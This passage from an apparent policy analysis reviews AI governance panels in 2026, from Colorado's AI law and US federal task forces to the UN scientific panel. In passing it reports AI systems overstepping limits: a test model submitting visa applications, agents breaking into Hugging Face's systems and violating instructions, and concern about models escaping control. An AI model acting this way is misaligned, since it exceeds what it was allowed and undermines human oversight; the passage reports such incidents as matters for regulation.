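The current law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), imposes duties on developers and deployers from 1 January 2027. Developers must document the intended uses and known limits of their systems. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system in a consequential decision, and explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the work.

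The 2024 act seems to have bound nobody in practice. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that it would never take effect. The text makes this less certain, because the section replacing the old act also starts on 1 January 2027, six months after the old act was due to start. However, only the attorney general could enforce the old act, and he said he would not do so that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

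### Whether the task force narrowed the dispute

One test is what became of the seven questions on which the task force reported firm disagreement.

| Disagreement in February 2025 | Outcome in the 2026 act |
|---|---|
| When AI is a "substantial factor" in a decision | A new test: the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome |
| Duty of care | Dropped; under existing discrimination law, developers and deployers share liability according to fault |
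| Exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees | No exemption by size, but all deployers have fewer duties |
| Chance to correct a breach before enforcement | 60 days where correction is possible, except for knowing or repeated breaches; this provision ends in 2030 |
| Trade secrets | Companies may withhold them but must say that they are withholding something |
| Right to appeal | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
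| The attorney general's rules and the start date | Rules due by 1 January 2027, when the duties begin |

The 2026 act settled all seven disputes, but the task force deserves little of the credit. The Colorado Sun reported at least three of them the day after Polis signed the 2024 act. The technology association objected to the right to appeal, and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets were too generous. Saunders and Scherer then joined the task force, which reported after five months of meetings that the parties still firmly disagreed about all three.

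The report's most useful part was probably the group of changes that depended on each other, since negotiators could see from it which concessions they would have to trade. The 2026 act made such a trade, in which companies escaped the duty of care and consumers kept the right to notice and an explanation. A summary by the legislature's staff, Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, says legislators passed the act "after convening several task forces", but that gives only the order of events.

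### Why the later group agreed

People who represent an interest on a panel compare any compromise with what they expect to get if the talks fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that consumer groups value the 2024 act at 8, a compromise at 5 and no law at 0, while companies value the act at 1, the compromise at 6 and no law at 9. If everyone is sure the act will take effect, the consumer groups refuse the compromise because they expect to get 8 without it. If everyone is sure the legislature will repeal the act, the companies refuse because they expect to get 9.

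Let *p* be the probability that the act takes effect if the talks fail. Failed talks are worth 8*p* to the consumer groups and 9 − 8*p* to the companies, so both prefer the compromise only when *p* is between 3/8 and 5/8. They may also disagree about *p*. If the consumer groups estimate it at 80% and the companies at 20%, each side expects to do better by holding out, and the talks fail.

In January 2025, the task force's members had little reason to agree, because they faced no outcome that all of them disliked. The act was a year from taking effect, with a whole legislative session in between. Scherer had called the act "as good as I could hope for", so his side had little reason to give anything up. Companies could hope for a delay or a repeal, and in August they got a delay.

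By March 2026 both sides had more to lose. The act was due to take effect in fifteen weeks, and the session would close on 13 May. Consumer groups had already seen the legislature postpone the law once. They also faced an executive order in which President Trump told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* (2026) called the order a potential wildcard.

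I infer this explanation from the timing, and there are others. Polis chose the working group's members himself, and people who negotiate in private can make concessions without their supporters watching. The timing still seems to me the likelier cause, because the pace of the meetings increased as the session began.

The 2024 act probably affected the bargain even though nobody enforced it. If Rodriguez had accepted a task force instead of a law, the companies could have left the talks without facing any new duties. They would then probably have had little reason to agree to notices, explanations and human review.

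### Who gained from the delays

Companies gained from every postponement because they could keep using AI in hiring and lending without the new duties. Legislators and consumer groups gained too. The original start date let Rodriguez get his bill signed by a governor who, people at the Capitol speculated, might veto it. The August delay spared legislators a decision on liability, and it left consumer groups with a law that was not yet in force but that Baisley would have repealed. The delays hurt people whom automated systems turned down for jobs or loans. Ordinary discrimination law still protected them, but they had to wait for the act's right to know that AI had been involved.

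The task force caused little of this delay, since it reported a year before the law was due to take effect. But it did take up part of the only full legislative session available for revising the law.

Defenders of the delay say it stopped an unworkable law. The technology association argued in 2024 that nobody understood how the requirements would apply in practice. It also pointed out that people cannot tell whether discrimination caused a decision, so they could appeal against any decision they disliked. Some companies and educational institutions warned that appeals would take up most of their staff. Nobody could check these predictions because the act never operated. Consumer representatives eventually accepted narrower appeals, which suggests either that the complaint had some merit or that they feared ending up with nothing.

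Critics say the delay gave opponents time to weaken the law, and a comparison of the two acts supports them. The 2026 act drops the duty of care, the impact assessments, the annual reviews and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. Several legislators who voted for it had misgivings, and one supporter said that "some regulation is better than none", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026).

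The critics' argument is weaker if they mean that Colorado could have had the 2024 act in force on time. Polis said he was comfortable with the bill because of its late start date, and he might have vetoed it without one. A better comparison is with August 2025, when legislators could have let the act take effect the following February as scheduled. Companies would then have had to comply while they argued for changes, and both sides would have had some evidence of how the appeals worked.

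Evidence about the replacement will take longer. From January 2028, the attorney general must report to the legislature each year how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how many companies got time to correct a breach.

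## The United States government: forums, task forces and a commission

Colorado's task force met under a law that would take effect unless somebody changed it. Federal panels have worked without such a law, and in early December 2026 the United States still had no general statute on frontier AI. By then Congress had sought advice through a commission on national security, a series of Senate forums and a House task force, and the White House was waiting for a report from its own task force.

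### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed in August 2018. It asked the commission to consider how the United States could develop AI for its security and defence, not whether to restrict AI. No restriction was on hold until the commission reported.

The commission had 15 members. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose one apiece, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The others included scientists, former officials and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, all of which sold computing services to the government or hoped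 to. The commission met in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the law on advisory committees required it to open its meetings.

The commission wrote much of its advice as draft law. It sent Congress batches of recommendations in 2020, while the armed services committees were working on the next defence bill. Its final report of March 2021, more than 700 pages long, included an appendix of legislative text. Draft text lets congressional aides start looking for votes without first having to find someone to turn a general principle into a clause and work out which committee handles it.

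Several of the early recommendations got into the defence act for 2021. The act made the Pentagon's AI centre answer to the deputy defence secretary rather than to the secretary, as the commission had wanted. It let the Pentagon set up a steering committee on emerging technology, which the commission had wanted to include the intelligence agencies. It also started the planning for a national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. The research pool also had sponsors in Congress and advocates at Stanford, among them Fei-Fei Li, who later led California's working group. Counting all three measures as successes for the commission could therefore overstate its influence.

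The commission's more ambitious proposals were less successful. The next defence act did not create the White House technology council that the commission wanted the vice president to lead, or the academy it proposed for training civil servants in digital skills.

This record is a poor guide to how a panel on AI safety would fare. The commission mostly proposed that the government should organise itself better and spend more, and no company had to stop doing anything. The leaders of the defence committees that received its advice had also helped choose its members.

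### The Senate forums and the House task force

Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a new regulator that would license the developers of advanced models. Five days later, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened the first of nine AI Insight Forums.

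Schumer ran the forums with one other Democrat and two Republicans, and more than 150 people had taken part by the last session on 6 December. The first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer said everyone raised a hand when he asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, but this was easy to agree to because the role was not specified. Reporters could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the secrecy, and Hawley stayed away, comparing the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies.

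The four senators published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. They endorsed the national security commission's target of $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and encouraged Senate committees to consider legislation on a long list of subjects. Unlike the commission, they did not supply the text of any bills.

The House set up a task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Its leaders were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, who both have degrees in computer science. The task force favoured small steps and wanted existing agencies to keep regulating the industries they already supervised. Its report, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, came out on 17 December, shortly before Trump returned to office. That Congress had only 17 days left, so the report could only serve as advice to the next one.

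The later federal law that most clearly matches the senators' roadmap is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The roadmap had supported considering a law on such images, but victims and their families had also campaigned for one, and Congress might well have passed it without any panel. The act also has little to do with the safety of frontier models. A bill more relevant to frontier safety would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in statute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

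Critics complained that Congress had spent the period of greatest interest listening rather than legislating. The forums and the roadmap took eight months, and by the time the committees received the roadmap, an election campaign was under way. The usual reply is that there was no majority for a stronger law. Republicans controlled the House, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats and their allies had 51.

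The reply is convincing for a licensing law, which needed nine Republican votes and had one Republican co-author. The critics have a better case on smaller measures. The institute bill had sponsors from both parties and may have failed for lack of time rather than support, in which case eight more months could have helped. Even so, committees were free to draft bills during the forums, and it was the Senate's leaders who chose to put the forums first.

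Later, in July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote suggests how far they agreed. Almost all of them could accept letting the states regulate without having to agree on a single federal rule.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the technology companies' voluntary accord. Apart from Clayton and his three vice chairs, its members include Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, lists two outside participants, the venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Sacks isn't much of an outsider, since he was Trump's chief AI adviser before Clayton and co-chairs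 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

The Force is partly an advisory panel, but it also coordinates federal policy, and several of its members run agencies that can act without waiting for its report. Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the Force's vice chairs.

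At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and divided up the work.

| Work | Leader | Leader's other post |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents, and the response to them | Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC |
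| Carrying out the White House accord | Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross | Director of national intelligence; national cyber director |
| Study of AI risks | David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science advisers |

The deadline depends on when the 120 days began. Counting from Trump's announcement gives 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from the adoption of the charter, which gives 12 February. The charter also allows the Force to continue past the deadline or hand its functions to an agency.

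Gold lists three areas that the science advisers' study will cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last comes closest to the fears behind the alarm of 2026, but members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

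Michael has the most practical assignment, which is to develop a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and the vice chairs had already told companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before the Force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A requirement to give early warning would be easier to enforce if laboratories had a legal duty to notify the government and a rule defined "delayed".

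The Justice Department formed a separate AI task force under a memorandum of 13 October. It is the department's main point of contact with the Force, and it also advises on legislation that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors are supposed to notify the task force, if it asks them to, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. National Law Review points out that such notification tends to slow investigations. If so, coordinating enforcement could delay some of it, which would favour the companies under investigation.

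### The administration's case and its critics

On 30 September, before he had a panel to study the question, Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models, arguing that other countries would carry on while the United States held back. He also argued that consumer protection and product liability laws already cover the harm AI might do, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He cited aviation as a model, saying the country had promoted the industry and safety at the same time.

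Kupor made a similar case on 12 October, saying in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that "no magical kill switch" would stop adversaries if America slowed down. But he also wanted companies to test their products before release and notify the government of problems, and he said the task force was looking for ways to check safety claims independently. One possibility was for outside auditors to report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce compliance.

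The argument about adversaries is a serious objection to a pause by one country, but a much weaker one to compulsory incident reports or audits. These would take some staff time and reduce a laboratory's secrecy somewhat, but would not require it to stop training. Kupor seems to see the difference, since he supports both reports and audits in some form.

Clayton's comparison with aviation helps his critics more than him, because aviation grew under binding rules. The federal government has licensed pilots and certified aircraft since 1926, and airlines could not opt out. He also cited the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, but the securities industry also grew under laws that require companies to disclose information and have their accounts audited.

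Democrats have objected mainly that no law backs the Force. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. A president can dissolve or ignore a body he created, and the companies know that. Even if Michael designed an excellent reporting system, he could still depend on the laboratories' willingness to use it.

The Force also started with some of its conclusions already made. Its charter calls for addressing the threats from AI while preventing overregulation, and officials told the Wall Street Journal that it would leave industry as the main vehicle for managing risk. Cambridge's city manager had kept biologists off his board so that it would not start with conclusions. Trump chose a chair who had already stated his views publicly, and the man leading the risk study used to run the policy whose risks he is now studying.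 They may still recommend one or two obligations, but a pause was never a realistic outcome.

The Force probably didn't delay a law, since none was coming that autumn. But a report due in February was useful to the administration in October, a month before an election in which AI had become an issue.

### The first two months

The Force had set deadlines by early December but had reported little about the risks themselves. On 3 December its members met six companies that had signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable they agreed:

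- By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety.
- By the same date, it is to announce a process for checking that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- Also by 31 January, it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord.

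The closest thing to an interim finding came at the same meeting, where officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The White House's statement gives this conclusion without the analysis, so its readers cannot check it.

The Force will have to report on whether the accord works when there is almost no experience of it. By 12 February, an auditor that starts on 31 December will have worked for about six weeks, and the minimum standards will be less than two weeks old. The Force could recommend waiting for more evidence and use the charter's provision for an extension. That would be reasonable if the auditors had real access and published what they found. If they report only to company boards, the government may learn very little from another few months.

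### The proposal for a congressional commission

On 23 October Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary in the Biden administration, proposed a commission that would answer to Congress. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for an initial report within six months. Members would include the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers.

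She would ask it four questions. What should the federal government do about AI, and what expertise does it lack? What are the duties of developers and those who deploy their systems, and how should the government enforce them? What information should companies, agencies and allied governments share? Which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent?

Baird tries to keep the commission from delaying urgent measures. She wants the government to require both independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews right away, while the commission works on the wider framework. This division is sensible because officials can learn from the first reviewers before they design a permanent system. But making either measure compulsory would probably take an act of Congress, and opponents could use the commission as an excuse to wait for its report, even if Baird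 recommends against waiting.

Six months is also optimistic. The national security commission first met about seven months after Trump signed the law that created it, because so many people had to choose members. If the new Congress passed a similar law early in 2027, commissioners might not start until the summer.

Baird answers doubts about speed with a precedent from 2002. The Markle Foundation, which she then ran, convened a private task force on how intelligence agencies should share information. The task force produced a blueprint in its first six months, and agencies began to carry out its recommendations before the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 took them up. Baird is describing her own organisation's success, so her account should be read with some caution. But the example shows how a private group could start collecting evidence while Congress was still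 choosing commissioners.

A commission created by statute would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The House could avoid this by voting on its own to create a select committee, a temporary committee of its members. It could hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it would lack the independent experts and former officials that Baird wants. Republicans might also treat its report as a Democratic document.

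### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. When they nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker, the Associated Press had called 257 House seats for them and 171 for the Republicans, with seven uncalled, according to Figueroa and Miranda's *Jeffries Chosen To Lead US House Dems*. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that they had at least 54 Senate seats, with two races uncalled.

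The result makes it much more likely that the House will vote on an AI bill. In September Jeffries had said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). His party drew on scepticism about the technology in its campaign, according to *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026). Lieu, who helped lead the House task force of 2024, will chair the Democratic caucus. He already has 89 recommendations that members of both parties signed. However, they date from before the incidents of 2026 and favour smaller steps than many Democrats now want.

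Voters' demands are less clear. In exit polls, 56% called the regulation of AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. That figure combines two issues, so it may include voters who are angry about data centres and their electricity bills but have no opinion on who should audit frontier models.

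Jeffries has not settled what regulation he will push for, and AI isn't among the priorities that Figueroa and Miranda list for him, which include healthcare costs, immigration and oversight of the war in Iran. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House science committee, names AI as a priority. But she told FedScoop, in *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, that she expects the politics around AI to make legislating on it harder than on quantum technology or nuclear fusion. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with no power to advance a bill.

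Congress will find it easier to investigate than to pass laws. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the plans that lawmakers have announced. Many of these plans concern other matters, such as how advanced Nvidia chips reached China and how the Department of Homeland Security uses technology companies' products. A committee could also subpoena the evidence behind the Force's conclusions, which would partly make up for the Force's lack of independence.

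Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four to six Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, depending on the two uncalled races. That looks possible, since members of both parties had already sponsored bills on audits and shutdown mechanisms. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the override, it would need 11 to 13 Republican senators and 26 to 33 House Republicans.

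On 1 January 2021, Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence act for that year, which contained the national security commission's early recommendations on AI. His objections had nothing to do with AI, and members of both parties wanted the rest of the act. Supporters of an AI law could also attach a few clauses to the next defence bill, but the clauses would have to be narrow enough for the armed services committees to accept.

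A duty to report serious incidents is probably the best candidate. The Force has to consider one, Kupor says companies should notify the government, and OpenAI told the Australian parliament that it would support mandatory reporting there. If the Force recommended such a duty in February, Republicans could vote for it without defying the president, but if it recommended a voluntary system instead, they would have a reason to vote no.

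## International scientific panels: assessment without policy recommendations

Clayton's task force, like nearly every panel discussed so far, has to recommend policy to a government. Governments ask the researchers on an international scientific panel only what the evidence shows, how certain it is and where experts disagree, and then choose the policy themselves. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988.

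Two international panels now assess AI without recommending policy. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in Britain, and the other belongs to the United Nations. Uptake of recommendations is a poor measure of their success because they make none. Researchers can still ask whether the panels give governments shared facts and terms for debate, and whether governments then act.

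### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the participating countries agreed to support a report on the science of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chaired it. The UK government published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The second edition came out in February 2026, before a summit in New Delhi.

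*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the second edition. These representatives comment on drafts but do not approve the text. The more than 100 independent experts had full discretion over the content.

The IPCC gives governments more power than the AI report does, because their delegates approve its summary for policymakers line by line. A government can use that power to soften a sentence, but will then find the summary hard to disown. Governments that help with the AI report cannot soften it, but remain free to disregard it. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page on the second edition, *International AI safety report 2026*, Liming Zhu of the national science agency represented Australia on the advisory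 panel. Two months before that edition appeared, the Australian government published its national plan without the mandatory guardrails it had once proposed.

### How the UN panel came about

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report of September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations, and the first was to create an international scientific panel. Three days later, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to a panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026.

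The other recommendations have had mixed results.

| Recommendation in 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Adopted in weaker form, with one session in 2026 and one planned for 2027 |
| Exchange on AI standards | Partly adopted, through a shared database of standards |
| Network for building countries' AI capacity | Unfinished; in July 2026 Guterres was still promising proposals on capacity |
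| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Global framework for AI data | No framework specific to AI; a UN working group is studying data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Adopted in weaker form, as an office for digital technology in general |

Member states were quickest to adopt the proposals that cost little and bound nobody. The fund, which needs contributions, had made the least progress.

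Even the panel's creation is doubtful evidence of the advisory body's influence. France and Canada had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and governments had been negotiating the Compact for months before the body finished its work. Its final report came out three days before the Compact was adopted, too late to have persuaded them. The interim report, published in December 2023, is more likely to have influenced them. But Guterres had chosen the body's members and wanted the UN to have a role in AI, so he might well have proposed a panel without their advice.

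The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and criticised how the UN had chosen its members. Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

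### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The General Assembly asked them to synthesise existing research, so they do not run experiments. Because it also restricted them to non-military uses of AI, they left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological risks.

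The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them, and that a few companies and countries controlled the most powerful systems. It also found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. It described the evidence as thin on several questions, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it helps people make biological weapons.

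At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. He said that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

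The panel does not quite keep assessment separate from policy recommendations. It wrote that AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, without the kind of independent assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, and few readers will take this as a neutral observation. It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. Journalists have presented the panel as making recommendations. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reported that the panel "calls for" stronger independent evaluation and common standards. Common Dreams had reported in February, before the panel's first meeting, that it was calling for a global governance framework.

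### Following one term: the "evidence dilemma"

If these panels structure debate, we should expect other people to use their terms when they argue. The "evidence dilemma" is a good term to follow because it concerns when to legislate. It seems to have entered policy debate through the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and his co-authors used the term to mean that a government acting on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

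The idea dates back at least to 1980, when David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can't foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to control, and that by the time they understand the effects, it has become hard to change. AI researchers renamed a version of this problem and applied it to a technology that changes within months.

California's working group discussed the same problem in June 2025, but Governor Newsom had already raised it in his September 2024 veto message, where he rejected both waiting for a catastrophe and regulating without empirical analysis. The Safety Report came out four months after that message, so he did not get the argument from that edition.

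The UN report's executive summary uses the term more narrowly. It explains that policymakers need evidence, but that it may arrive too late for them to use, and it leaves out the risk of acting too early. Ressa included that risk at the launch, saying that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also "when it acts without it". Press coverage mostly omitted it. The Next Web used the term and explained that technology has often moved on by the time enough evidence accumulates. The Indian Express described the dilemma as a danger of responding only after serious harm. Without the risk of acting too early, the dilemma becomes an argument for acting soon. Guterres made the same argument on the day of the launch, telling governments "do not wait".

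Bengio chairs both panels and the UN report cites the Safety Report, so the phrase's appearance in the UN report shows little about how persuasive it was. The press coverage is better evidence that the UN panel spread the phrase, because reporters could have described the problem without it.

Legislators had been having this argument in their own words. In September 2026 Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, while Hakeem Jeffries wanted it to act urgently. Each was emphasising one half of the dilemma. If both adopted the term, they would sound more alike but would still disagree, because the term does not specify how much evidence is enough. Both supporters of a bill and people who want to postpone it can cite the dilemma. A law whose duties began automatically once tests detected a certain capability would be better evidence of influence, because legislators would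 have had to decide in advance what evidence they were waiting for.

A panel's figures may spread more easily than its concepts. The panel reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. The first reporter to ask a question at the launch added the two figures together. But The Indian Express also gave the American figure as a share of global AI computing capacity, which is a broader claim than the panel made.

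### What governments did in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, so governments had less than a week to read the report. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The Dialogue produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no binding commitments.

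The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. First, AI holds promise as well as risks, and countries need the capacity to use it, not just access. Second, large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist. Third, governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, at every stage. Fourth, nobody can govern AI alone. The panel had covered all of this, but the co-chairs did not include its warning that nobody can guarantee control over advanced AI.

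Governments had other priorities before the report existed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments were the only group in the consultations for the Dialogue to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Protecting children was not a new idea either, since G7 leaders had made commitments on it in June. The agreement in Geneva would probably have looked much the same without the panel.

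Some leaders did take up the more alarming findings. In *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, a participant's account, Richardson (2026) describes several who warned that companies were moving towards AI that improves itself with less human control. Of the people who discussed the meeting with Tanner and colleagues later that month, some thought the panel had usefully extended the UN's discussion from capacity-building into safety, while others found the Dialogue abstract.

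The United States had voted against the panel but still took part, sending a White House adviser rather than a minister. In February Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By June a State Department official still opposed global standards but was open to some coordination on actual harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

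In Geneva the American adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth. According to Richardson, she said that companies often understand the scope of AI development better than governments do, so governments should involve industry in shaping standards. The panel had reported much the same knowledge gap, but as a reason to worry, because outsiders mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. This fits Bengio's distinction between truth and preferences rather well, since the two sides agreed on a fact but drew opposite conclusions from it.

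That month, 29 countries made a firmer commitment at a conference in Shanghai, where they signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. They were evidently willing to create new institutions, but China's diplomacy explains this one better than anything the scientists wrote.

### Objections and replies

One criticism is that consensus weakens the findings. Ressa more or less conceded this when she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and said that the most contested findings had needed the most negotiation. She argued that governments can rely on a minimum that 40 scientists from very different countries accept. That is an advantage when the members include Americans, Chinese and a Russian, but readers cannot see which concerns went beyond that minimum. The Warnock Report printed its members' dissents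 with their names, whereas the UN panel only states that no member is expected to endorse every point. The panel could also publish dissents without recommending anything.

Critics also question the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel's value comes from its independence and that the report does not establish it. The members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but a UN office runs their secretariat with money from Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund. Independence matters most where the UN has its own interest, as in the remark about a UN-based platform for talks.

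The third complaint is that annual reports lag behind the technology. The panel's data ran only to May, and fifteen days after the panel published its report, Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The incident supported the panel's general warning that agents were already violating instructions. But an official deciding how quickly companies should report such a break-in would have learned more from an investigation of the incident than from the report.

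Both panels have tried to publish more often. Bengio's team issued two shorter updates to the Safety Report in October and November 2025, between the full editions. The UN panel can update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to a transcript from the United Nations, and it can publish briefs on single subjects whenever it likes. The subjects it named in July included the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, but it left the list open for pressing issues as they arise, so a brief on the summer's incidents would fit its plans. (The EU's scientific panel can instead send an alert about a particular model.)

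But a panel that only reviews existing research still has to wait for new studies, even if it reports more often. Bengio said that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, during which the technology keeps improving.

The most serious doubt is whether governments will ignore the evidence. At the launch, an AFP reporter pointed out that the IPCC had also begun by describing the science, and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that the UN had given the policy question to the Dialogue, and that scientists, including him, could still campaign outside the panel. But no government has to act on the panel's findings or even respond to them, and it would be hard to draft a duty to respond to a report with no recommendations.

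Avoiding recommendations did not win over the United States either, because it had voted against the panel before the panel had written anything. It may have helped with other governments, such as China and Russia, which supported the panel but might not have done so if it could recommend policy.

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and its members' terms run until early 2029. But according to Tanner and colleagues, the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, the forum that is supposed to act on the panel's reports, in New York in May 2027. Unless the Assembly authorises more, the scientists will still be writing reports after the Dialogue has ended.

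## Citizens' assemblies: panels of the public

The organisers of a citizens' assembly want to know what its members, who are chosen by lot, prefer after several days studying the evidence, whereas Bengio and Ressa tried to keep their colleagues' preferences out of the UN report. Ireland's assembly on abortion and France's on climate change show how differently governments can treat an assembly's results. Citizens' panels on AI have so far been shorter and less prominent.

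### How an assembly works

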